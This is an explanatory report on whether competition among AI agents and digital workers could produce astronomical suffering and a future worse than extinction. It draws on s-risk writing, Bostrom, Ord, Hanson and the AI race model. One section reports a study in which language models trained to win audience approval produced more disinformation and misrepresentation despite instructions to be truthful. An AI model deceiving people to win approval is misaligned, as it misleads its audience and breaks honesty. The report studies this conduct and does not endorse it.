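# Could competition among AI agents make the future worse than extinction?

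## What would make a future worse than extinction?

A competitive future is a lasting future whose main features result from rivalry among agents, almost none of whom chose it. The agents may be states, companies, or AI systems, including those that act for human owners. Researchers who study advanced AI discuss the idea because AI agents could work, bargain and fight very quickly and in enormous numbers, and the resulting arrangements might last a very long time.

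Writers on suffering risks, or s-risks, argue that the future could hold more suffering than happiness, which would make it worse than an empty universe. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) starts from the more familiar idea that a single person's life can be worse than death. It cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. It adds that people in several countries have chosen legal euthanasia over going on living. The euthanasia evidence is firmer, since the patients were mostly guessing about conditions they had not lived through. This evidence shows that people consider some conditions worse than death, but not that a whole civilisation could end up in such a state.

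### Two definitions of s-risk

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", meaning far more than Earth has seen in its whole history.

A civilisation can pass that threshold just by being large. Suppose humanity settles a million planets, each with about as much happiness and suffering as Earth has now. Their total suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, so this future would count as a realised s-risk. Yet many people would consider it acceptable, and few would describe it as hell.

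A second definition uses a different standard of comparison. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last revised 2019), an essay by David Althaus and Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. That expectation includes only suffering that people's actions could affect. The million Earths would therefore qualify only if they made up a sizeable part of the suffering that we could still cause or prevent, and they may not if much worse outcomes are realistic possibilities. This definition makes the label depend on a forecast, so people with different forecasts will disagree about what counts as an s-risk. The older definition is easier to apply, so this report uses "s-risk" in that sense from here on.

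Both definitions concern how much suffering a future contains and leave out happiness. A future can contain a terrible amount of suffering and a far larger amount of good.

### Bostrom's grid and its empty column

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a disaster affects: one person, a region, the whole world, many generations, or almost all future generations, which he calls pan-generational. Severity is how badly it affects them, from imperceptible (the loss of one hair) through endurable (a stolen car) to crushing (death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life). Existential risks are pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. They threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction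 of its potential.

Beyond "crushing" Bostrom prints one more label in brackets, "hellish". He explains in a note that on some theories of value there are states much worse than nonexistence or death, and that one could extend the axis to fit them in. Then he leaves the matter alone. His earlier grid, in *Existential Risks* (2002), had no such column at all and stopped at "terminal". Sotala and Gloor went back to a simple version of the grid and filled the column in:

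| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | The ozone layer gets thinner | Humanity dies out | The whole world becomes a hellscape |
| Personal | A thief takes someone's car | Someone dies | Someone is tortured at length and then killed |

The EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, calls an outcome in the top right box a "hellish existential catastrophe". Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

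Bostrom's framework allows for such cases, though he does not explore them. He writes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. An extinction that prevented a global hellscape would fit that description.

### Three outcomes, only one of them below zero

Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude score to judge when a future with suffering is worse than no future. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. They then distinguish three outcomes.

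- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and the population is so big that this fraction alone outdoes all the suffering in Earth's history. Everybody else may be doing well.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

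A hypothetical civilisation has a bad early age and a good later one. A trillion people live in the early age and 60 per cent of them are mostly unhappy, so it scores −200 billion and is a net suffering outcome. A quadrillion people live in the later age and 90 per cent of them are mostly happy, so it scores +800 trillion. The unhappy 10 per cent are 100 trillion people, hundreds of times the number of humans who have lived so far, so if they suffer badly enough the later age is also an astronomical suffering outcome. The whole history still scores almost +800 trillion, so on this way of counting the future is better than nothing, even with two of the three outcomes. Only the third, the pan-generational outcome, takes in every life, so only that one makes the whole future net-negative.

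Sotala and Gloor expect that classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept an astronomical or a net suffering outcome in exchange for greater happiness elsewhere. But they expect the same people would reject a pan-generational one under all circumstances.

The score's weakness is that it counts happy and unhappy people without measuring how intense their happiness or suffering is. If nine people are happy at +1 each and a tenth suffers at −20, the sum is −11. A future made up of such groups is net-negative even though the happy outnumber the unhappy nine to one. The real test is therefore the sum of value, which the head count approximates when good and bad lives are about equally intense.

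The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay has an example that shows how lopsided things can be in the other direction. Some event creates 10^25 unhappy beings (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk by anybody's definition. But there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and each sufferer would have to be ten billion times as badly off as a happy being is well off before the total came down to zero. Althaus and Gloor conclude that it is no existential catastrophe, except perhaps in the weak sense that the 10^25 could have been happy too. (A suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness, may yield a different verdict.)

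An existential catastrophe can also happen without astronomical suffering, for example if humanity died out painlessly and nothing sentient came after. Michael Aird's *Venn Diagrams of Existential, Global, and Suffering Catastrophes* (2020) warns against the common mistakes of treating s-risks as a kind of existential risk and treating the two as entirely separate. The categories overlap, and a net-negative competitive future would fall into both.

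### Ord's three dystopias

The closest established term for the competitive future is "unrecoverable dystopia", which the philosopher Toby Ord uses in *The Precipice* (2020) for a future in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord counts it as one of three kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, all of which lock humanity into a bad set of futures. He divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them.

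An *undesired dystopia* is a future that almost nobody wants. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia illustrates it with a toy case from the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it, because whoever stops first dies and there is no ruler to overthrow.

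In an *enforced dystopia*, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and the same entry suggests North Korea as a real one on a local scale. In a *desired dystopia*, most people are content with the arrangement. Ord's examples, which Aird quotes, include a world where people never recognise some key form of injustice, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world where people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

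Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", presumably compared with the best attainable future. Read literally, the phrase covers futures with slightly positive or zero value and leaves open whether the value can be negative. His categories, which sort dystopias by who wanted them, do not settle this. A world of unfeeling machines has zero value on any view that ties value to conscious experience. Alexander's shock society could have negative value, though that depends a good deal on what life is like during the sixteen hours a day without shocks. For a classical utilitarian, even a world that permanently gave everyone the life of today's most privileged people might count as a dystopia, because so much more was possible, although every life in it would be good. A competitive future could therefore be an undesired dystopia whether its value was positive, zero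 or negative.

### Where zero lies

There are two zeros to keep track of. For a single life, zero is the level at which living is neither better nor worse than never existing. For a whole future, zero is a universe with no sentient life. Simple arithmetic connects them if the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it:

total value = number of lives × average welfare

An empty universe has no lives, so its total welfare is zero. A populated one has a negative total exactly when its average life falls below the neutral level, the point at which a life becomes worth living. In a future of 10^35 lives that are barely worth living, a small mistake about where that level lies changes the total from an enormous positive number to an enormous negative one.

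Human extinction may not have zero value. Other animals could live on, or an AI system that had wiped out humans might run huge numbers of simulations with sentient beings inside, a case that Aird includes. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how good the long-term future could be, treats both human extinction and takeover by a misaligned AI as "roughly zero-value" futures. This is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out the cases at issue here. The clearest comparison is with an extinction that comes soon, is painless, and leaves no sentient life behind.

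In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) measures the value of humanity's future as the difference in value between having that future and immediate, painless extinction, so the comparison needs no absolute zero point for value. An existential catastrophe is then, roughly, an event that destroys a large fraction of that expected value. She suggests 90 per cent as the threshold, and finds 50 per cent reasonable too. Suppose the future is worth 100 units more than extinction. An event that reduces this to 5 units destroys 95 per cent of the value, so it is an existential catastrophe, even though survival is still better than extinction. An event that reduces it to −20 destroys 120 per cent, and any loss above 100 per cent leaves a future worse than extinction.

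One way to define such units is with gambles. According to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a near-ideal future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the near-ideal future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. The same method extends below zero. If certain extinction is exactly as good as a coin toss between the near-ideal future and a dreadful one, the dreadful future is as far below zero as the near-ideal one is above it.

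### Who decides, and for how many

Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government or a single dominant AI system could be one, whether or not it is benign. In a *multipolar* world, several powerful agents compete and none can overrule the others.

Bostrom thinks humanity may get only one good chance at forming a singleton, around the time its technology approaches the limits of what is feasible. If humanity splits into competing factions instead, nobody may be able to reunite them. He lists three ways the factions could then reduce the value of the future. One is war between major powers, though he doubts that it would go on forever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it. Another is harmful evolutionary and economic competition among machine intelligences. The third is a race between rival replicators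 to colonise space, in which they burn up its resources to stay ahead. He describes the result as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". This describes waste, and the s-risk literature adds the question of whether anyone would suffer in such a future.

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, make the numbers far larger. Bostrom first estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, assuming one habitable planet for every thousand stars and a billion people on each for a billion years. He then supposes that people build computers around the stars and run emulations of human brains on them. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second, and a brain needs about 10^17, so one star could support about 10^25 minds at a time. Over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, a single star would yield about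 5 × 10^34 years of experience, more than the biological estimate for the whole reachable universe. For all the stars together, Bostrom's lower bound is 10^54 years.

If one mind in a trillion suffered, there would still be ten trillion sufferers around each star, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. So if there are ever digital minds that can feel, which is an open question, only a tiny fraction of them would need to suffer for an s-risk to be realised. The same multiplication applies to happiness, so the size of a future doesn't show whether its overall value is positive or negative.

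### The argument

The case that a competitive future would be worse than extinction has four steps.

1. Competition among powerful agents persists, and no agent or alliance gets to decide the overall shape of the future.
2. That competition produces suffering on an astronomical scale.
3. Across everyone who will ever live, the suffering outweighs the good.
4. Therefore the future ranks below extinction.

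Premise 1 is an assumption here and could be false. A world government might ban the practices that competition rewards, or rival states might agree to avoid them. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If competition does persist, the argument depends on premises 2 and 3, and a good case for premise 2 does not establish premise 3. The 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones satisfy premise 2, but they fall far short of satisfying premise 3 unless suffering counts for vastly more than happiness.

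## How can competition produce suffering that no competitor wants?

Hardly anybody wants suffering for its own sake, so premise 2 needs an explanation of how rivals who don't want it could still produce it on a huge scale. The spread of farming, an example from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, provides part of the explanation. Farmers got more food out of a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but nobody could decide on humanity's behalf whether the change was worth it.

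Assadi calls a competitive future "evolutionary" without implying that the result is good or bad, and leaves that judgment to later work.

Assadi suspects that people in rich countries are only temporarily free to choose less competitive practices. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. Choices like this may make it seem far-fetched that competition could produce suffering nobody wants. They are possible because incomes are far above subsistence for now, and technology changes so fast that the practices suited to one era have little time to crowd out others before the next begins. If growth and invention eventually stop, the most competitive practices will have enough time to displace the rest.

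World government, agreement between rivals or easy defence could still prevent a competitive future. Assadi reasons that if such a future is inevitable when none of them appears, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, that probability is at least 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). This leaves aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

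### An empty future and a joyless one

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways competition could ruin the future while technology and the economy keep advancing. He imagines that people can make "uploads", computer emulations of their own brains.

In the case he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads start to hire specialist modules for parts of their own thinking, such as arithmetic, language and managing their personal lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and get outcompeted. Eventually there may be nothing left but modules and colonies of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society would be rich and extremely capable, but nobody would be there to benefit.

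In the other case, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but love, games, art and friendship no longer help anybody compete. Success comes instead from endless repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom takes these cases seriously because uploads would be easy to copy. Human incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and the population grows slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would be an adult, so the population could double in days. Resources could not keep up with unrestricted copying, which is exponential. Even if a civilisation expanded into space at the speed of light, the rate at which it gained resources would grow only with the square of time. Income per mind would fall until it barely covered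 the cost of existing.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Minds that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and an auditor could check their abilities directly using fewer resources.

He is arguing against the comfortable view that evolution will keep improving things if people leave it alone, not predicting either future. He also doesn't argue that either future is net-negative. The outsourcers' society would have zero value, like Ord's world of unfeeling machines. The world of drudgery is "radically impoverished", so its value could be slightly above or below zero.

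Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the same mechanism more generally. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for the process that makes everyone give up what they value to keep up with everyone else. Somebody finds a way to gain an advantage by sacrificing something. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed. In one of his examples, rats on an island make art, and then food runs short. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no rat makes art.

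Alexander lists four restraints on this process:

- Resources may be so plentiful that nobody has to make the sacrifice.
- Bodies have limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them.
- Companies and politicians often have to please people in order to win.
- People can coordinate, through laws, customs and institutions.

He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he doubts that coordination will be strong enough to make up for it. *Meditations on Moloch* reaches the same outcome as the Mindless Outsourcers, because the last thing left to sacrifice is consciousness. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic, because the outlook improves if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than 100. That is plausible where a little kindness affects who wins, for example because customers will pay slightly more for decent treatment,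 but elsewhere competitors can lose however kind they are.

### From lost value to added suffering

Suppose half of all firms protect their workers' welfare and grow by 8 per cent per period, while the other half don't bother and grow by 10 per cent. After 100 periods the careful firms are about 2,200 times their original size and the careless ones about 13,800 times. The careful firms' share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent:

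1.08^100 / (1.08^100 + 1.10^100) ≈ 0.14

After 200 periods, the careful firms' share is below 3 per cent. No firm attacked another, and none needed to want this result. Bostrom points out that a group can lose such a competition even if its numbers don't fall, because it can still become an ever smaller part of the total. The careful firms in this example even grow, though they would shrink if all the firms had to divide a fixed stock of resources.

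Total welfare depends on how workers at the careless firms feel. Suppose that the number of workers is proportional to a firm's size and that each worker at a careful firm has a welfare of +1. If the careless firms run machines that feel nothing, the total is positive and far larger than it was at the start. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the same resources could have produced much more welfare, but it is better than an empty universe. The total becomes negative only if the average worker at a careless firm has a welfare below about −0.16.

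So the argument also needs the premise that either preventing suffering costs money and the sufferers can't make anyone pay, or suffering is useful to competitors, for example because it makes a worker try harder. According to Assadi, competition among digital minds might favour either more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's later worry that anxious or unhappy minds could be the most productive.

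Slavery provides some evidence on suffering as an input to production. Slave owners used pain to compel work, and Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic trade, in which ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. But Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that many ancient slave owners paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom because it was more profitable. Punishment works badly when an owner can't tell how hard a slave is trying. If that is right, cruelty is profitable mainly in work that is easy to supervise, and software might be very easy to supervise.

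Sotala and Gloor also give a more general reason for pessimism. Many things have to go right for a life to be good, and one failure can spoil it. So if competition changes society in ways that are effectively random with respect to welfare, most of the changes will be for the worse. They say this suggests massive suffering but doesn't guarantee it.

The argument sits awkwardly with Assadi's observation that today's world, which is largely a product of evolutionary processes, contains many good things.

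### Races

Competitors racing to build a technology first may skip precautions that would slow them down, and this can produce suffering as a by-product. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of such a race between teams developing AI.

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
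- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and runs from 0 to 1.

A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

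Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the AI works with probability s and a team values its own success e more than a rival's. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

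se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The formulas for teams that know more are longer, but they give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
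| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make things worse and, surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. However, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

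In this model the racers suffer from the disaster themselves, and nothing else stops them from cutting every corner. Suppose instead that the precaution protects the AIs, for example by checking whether training makes them suffer, and that skipping it does the racers no harm. The cost side of the equation then disappears. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities will cut this precaution to zero, whether there are two of them or fifty and however mild the enmity. (If capabilities are public, a clear leader can still afford some care, because it can give up part of its lead and win anyway.)

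Moderate concern for the AIs may not change this. Suppose enmity is at its maximum, µ = 1, and every team dislikes the harm to AIs no matter who causes it. With five teams, each would take precautions only if it considered that harm more than five times as bad as losing the race. A team that took precautions would bear the full competitive disadvantage, but would prevent the harm only if it won, which has a one-in-five chance of happening.

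But once a race ends, the winner could immediately start looking after its AIs, so the suffering would last only if competition continued or nobody bothered to fix the problem.

### Language models that compete for approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI systems to win over an audience makes them less honest. The study used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models wrote competing messages about each item. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and picked a favourite.

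El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check messages on 1,024 new items per task for various kinds of bad behaviour.

The clearest result came from Qwen on social media. After training with text feedback, it won about 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the election task, the same method raised Qwen's disinformation from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent. Llama won about 56 per cent of its sales contests, while its misrepresentation rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Some of the falsehoods were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. The models made false claims despite instructions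 to stay truthful.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The increase in dishonesty was less consistent. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education, the average increase in election disinformation disappeared, though populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. The abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is because it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

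El and Zou measured what the models wrote, not anyone's welfare, so their experiment bears on suffering only by analogy. It makes it more plausible that systems trained to win approval will disregard things the audience can't see, which could include a worker's pain.

### Factory farming

Factory farming is the best existing example of cost pressure causing suffering without malice. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food worldwide in 2012. The United States slaughters around ten billion land animals a year, about thirty per person.

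Farmers used to let chickens outdoors part of the time because birds without sunlight developed vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins made that unnecessary. Antibiotics then let farmers pack the birds closely together, and a typical chicken ended up with less floor space than a sheet of paper. This could happen without anyone disliking chickens, because a farmer who gave them more room had higher costs and most customers bought the cheaper meat. Alexander's restraints did little to protect the chickens, which can't resign, shop elsewhere or vote.

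Factory farming shows that an industry can create billions of lives that are plausibly worse than not existing, even though almost everyone involved would prefer the animals not to suffer. Competition isn't the only cause, since governments could ban the worst practices and many voters like cheap meat.

Ben West, a writer on effective altruism, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. He argues that people are "not evil, just lazy" (quoted by Sotala and Gloor). They accept cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, so they will probably drop it when something easier comes along. Trucks replaced working horses, and machines reduced the demand for forced labour. If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper than raising animals, factory farms could disappear even if people's morals don't improve. West admits that convenience could also produce suffering, for example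 if people wanted realistic game worlds and the easiest way to make them was to fill them with sentient characters.

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes the prediction about meat. Its author expects the technology that makes cultivated meat cheap to do the same for animal meat, through automated farms and better breeding. Both would cost so little that people would buy whichever they liked more, and only 13 per cent of consumers now say they would prefer cultivated meat. The author guesses an 80 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to cultivated meat and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance that meat made without living animals takes over most of the market, or 32 per cent overall. These guesses assume that humans as we know them are still around.

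This objection depends on people's attachment to real meat. Few people would insist on software that suffers, so West's argument may be stronger for digital workers than for chickens, provided that workers who don't suffer cost no more than those who do.

The same essay also gives a reason for hope. Farms treat animals badly because good treatment costs money, and a very rich society would hardly notice the cost. The author isn't sure whether races to the bottom would continue when the savings from cruelty were tiny. The growth example suggests that they would, but much more slowly. If protecting workers lowers a firm's growth by 0.02 percentage points instead of 2, the careful firms still have 49.5 per cent of the economy after 100 periods, and it takes about 10,000 periods for their share to fall to 14 per cent. That is a short time in a future that lasts for billions of years. But a levy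 of about 0.02 per cent per period on the careless firms would cancel their advantage if anyone had the power to collect it, and Bostrom thinks only a singleton would.

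## Would competing owners run digital workers that suffer?

A digital worker is a mind that runs on a computer and does economic work, whether or not it can feel anything. Its owner would face the same pressure to cut costs as a chicken farmer. But while a farmer has to raise every bird, the owner can copy one good digital worker like any other file.

### What copying does to wages

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out what an economy of copyable workers might look like. His workers are "ems", emulations of particular human brains, which Bostrom calls uploads. If the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour to rent and a job pays $5 an hour, whoever makes another copy can earn a profit of $4 an hour. Others make copies too, and the copies underbid one another until pay barely covers the hardware. Hanson expects this to happen once ems of about 1,000 people compete for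 jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds exist. Almost all wages would then be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

In a passage reprinted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson acknowledges assuming that enough ems will accept copying for low pay and that they won't band together to keep wages up. The first assumption looks safe, since copies of a single willing mind could fill a million jobs. Governments could restrict copying worldwide, but Hanson thinks this would take a lot of surveillance. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions a gentler safeguard, which is to make every mind support its copies with its own money. A commenter in the group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 18*, replies that lineages that spend most of their resources on copies would probably still make up most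 of the population. Most minds might then be poor, while a minority lived comfortably.

Human workers would compete with the same cheap labour. Epoch AI, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers it highly plausible that human wages will eventually fall too low to live on, because land and energy are limited. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, who would become very rich. As a group they could easily afford to treat digital workers well, but each would still be competing with the others.

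Copying also affects who gets the work. Today the best lawyer can take only so many cases, so the second-best lawyer can earn a living, but copies of the best em lawyer could take every case. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Members of these clans would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, but they would earn little for it because the most skilled ems would be as plentiful as any others.

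Suppose one mind completes 102 tasks per dollar of hardware and another completes 100. Competition among copies of the first pushes the price of a task down to 1/102 of a dollar. The second then earns only 98 cents for every dollar its hardware costs, so nobody keeps running it. A weak link between mood and output has little effect on which humans have jobs, but among copyable minds it could determine how nearly every worker feels, for better or worse. If a trillion ems belonged to 1,000 clans of equal size, each clan would have a billion members with much the same temperament.

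### Contented workers or a treadmill

Hanson expects most ems to be glad they exist. They might work twelve hours of each subjective day for very little money, and most would be temporary copies that end after a short task. But their poverty needn't involve hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, and they could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. Hanson also thinks productive people tend to be happier and less prone to anxiety and low mood, so the most copied ems would be too. He expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide.

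Slavery would be possible but barely profitable. An owner who seized the whole wage of an em earning $1.20 an hour would keep only 20 cents after paying for the hardware. This removes one motive for mistreating ems, but free ems would still face pressure to adopt whatever state of mind got the most work done. Hanson expects competition to encourage more punishment at work. He also expects most ems to fear mind theft, since a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy.

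Poor people are often more content than outsiders expect. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum-dwellers who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but still satisfied with many parts of them. Sotala and Gloor caution that life satisfaction is a judgement, separate from how often someone feels bad. An em could therefore consider its life worth living and still suffer a lot.

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is much less willing to extrapolate from human beings. He notes that people around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But an em's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In an unregulated competitive economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood earned them the most.

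Bostrom then describes the worst case, in which a worker runs on a steep treadmill with aching muscles and a pounding heart. The next break is more than 49 years away, and it will also be the worker's death. In Bostrom's words, "You wish you had not been born." He says nobody knows enough to rule this out, though he isn't predicting it. But if people do most jobs best in a state of joyful eagerness, he says, the em economy could be "quite paradisiacal", with workers in virtual mountain palaces and on virtual beaches.

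Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's optimism depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide. The objection is fair, though some evidence suggests they do coincide in humans. IZA World of Labor's *Are happy workers more productive?* reviews research in which happier people put in more effort and produced more, with no loss of quality. Most of this evidence comes from correlational or laboratory studies, and it compares happier people with less happy ones, not with people in agony.

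Hanson and Bostrom's disagreement depends mainly on how far anyone can edit a mind. Hanson assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so most of what psychologists know about productive people would apply to ems. If Bostrom is right that mood is easy to change, we can infer much less about ems from that knowledge. Hanson also expects, from a rough extrapolation of earlier eras, that the age of ems will last only a year or two. Even if he is right about ems, the value of the long-term future depends on what comes next.

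AI has also developed in a different order from the one Hanson assumed. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, a 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports that the language model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that its developer, Anthropic, adds to its systems. The company Eon Systems announced an emulated fruit fly, but a critic disputed that it was a real upload. Future digital workers are therefore more likely to descend from trained AI systems than from scanned brains. This weakens both Hanson's case, which relies on human psychology, and the treadmill, which relies on the reader knowing what exhaustion feels like in a human body.

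### When suffering would persist

There are three separate questions here: whether the workers are sentient, whether suffering makes them more useful, and what it would cost to remove. If they are sentient, suffering persists where removing it costs more than owners or regulators will pay. Per worker, this means

F/N + L > w + p

F is the one-off cost of redesigning the worker, N is the number of copies, and L is the value of any output lost. On the other side, w is what the owner will pay out of concern for the worker, and p is the penalty that regulators or customers impose for letting it suffer.

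The one-off cost of redesigning digital workers so that they don't suffer hardly matters if there are enough copies. A redesign that costs $1 billion comes to $1 each for a billion workers and a tenth of a cent each for a trillion. But if each worker produces $10,000 a year and the redesign cuts that by 2 per cent, the owner loses $200 per worker every year, however many copies there are. So whether competing owners would run workers that suffer depends mostly on whether suffering makes them more productive. It also depends on whether anyone detects the suffering, because until then nobody can act on it, whether out of conscience or because the law requires it.

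| Can the workers feel? | Effect of suffering on output | Likely result of competition |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | No welfare, so a total of zero |
| Yes | Lowers it | Owners remove the suffering to save money |
| Yes | None | Suffering lasts until somebody notices it and pays once to remove it |
| Yes | Raises it | Suffering lasts unless somebody keeps paying to prevent it |

### Would the workers be sentient?

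Bostrom thinks pain and pleasure might eventually disappear, because feelings may be a clumsy way to motivate an artificial agent, which could act on an explicit ranking of outcomes instead. Consciousness might disappear too, as it does in his earlier case of the Mindless Outsourcers. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes Bostrom's name for the resulting society, "a Disneyland with no children." Its total welfare would be zero, so it couldn't be net-negative.

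Misery would be under the same pressure as art and play. Competition harsh enough to abolish friendship would also abolish suffering, unless suffering pays.

Consciousness might survive competition if it is useful. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilisations end up conscious, because consciousness seems to help with planning, handling mental images and modelling oneself. He admits that he may just be failing to imagine how intelligence could work without it. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* summarises an essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth instead considers consciousness a property of living things, not of computation. If he is right, software on ordinary computers won't suffer however badly its owners treat it, so exploiting digital workers can't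 make the future net-negative.

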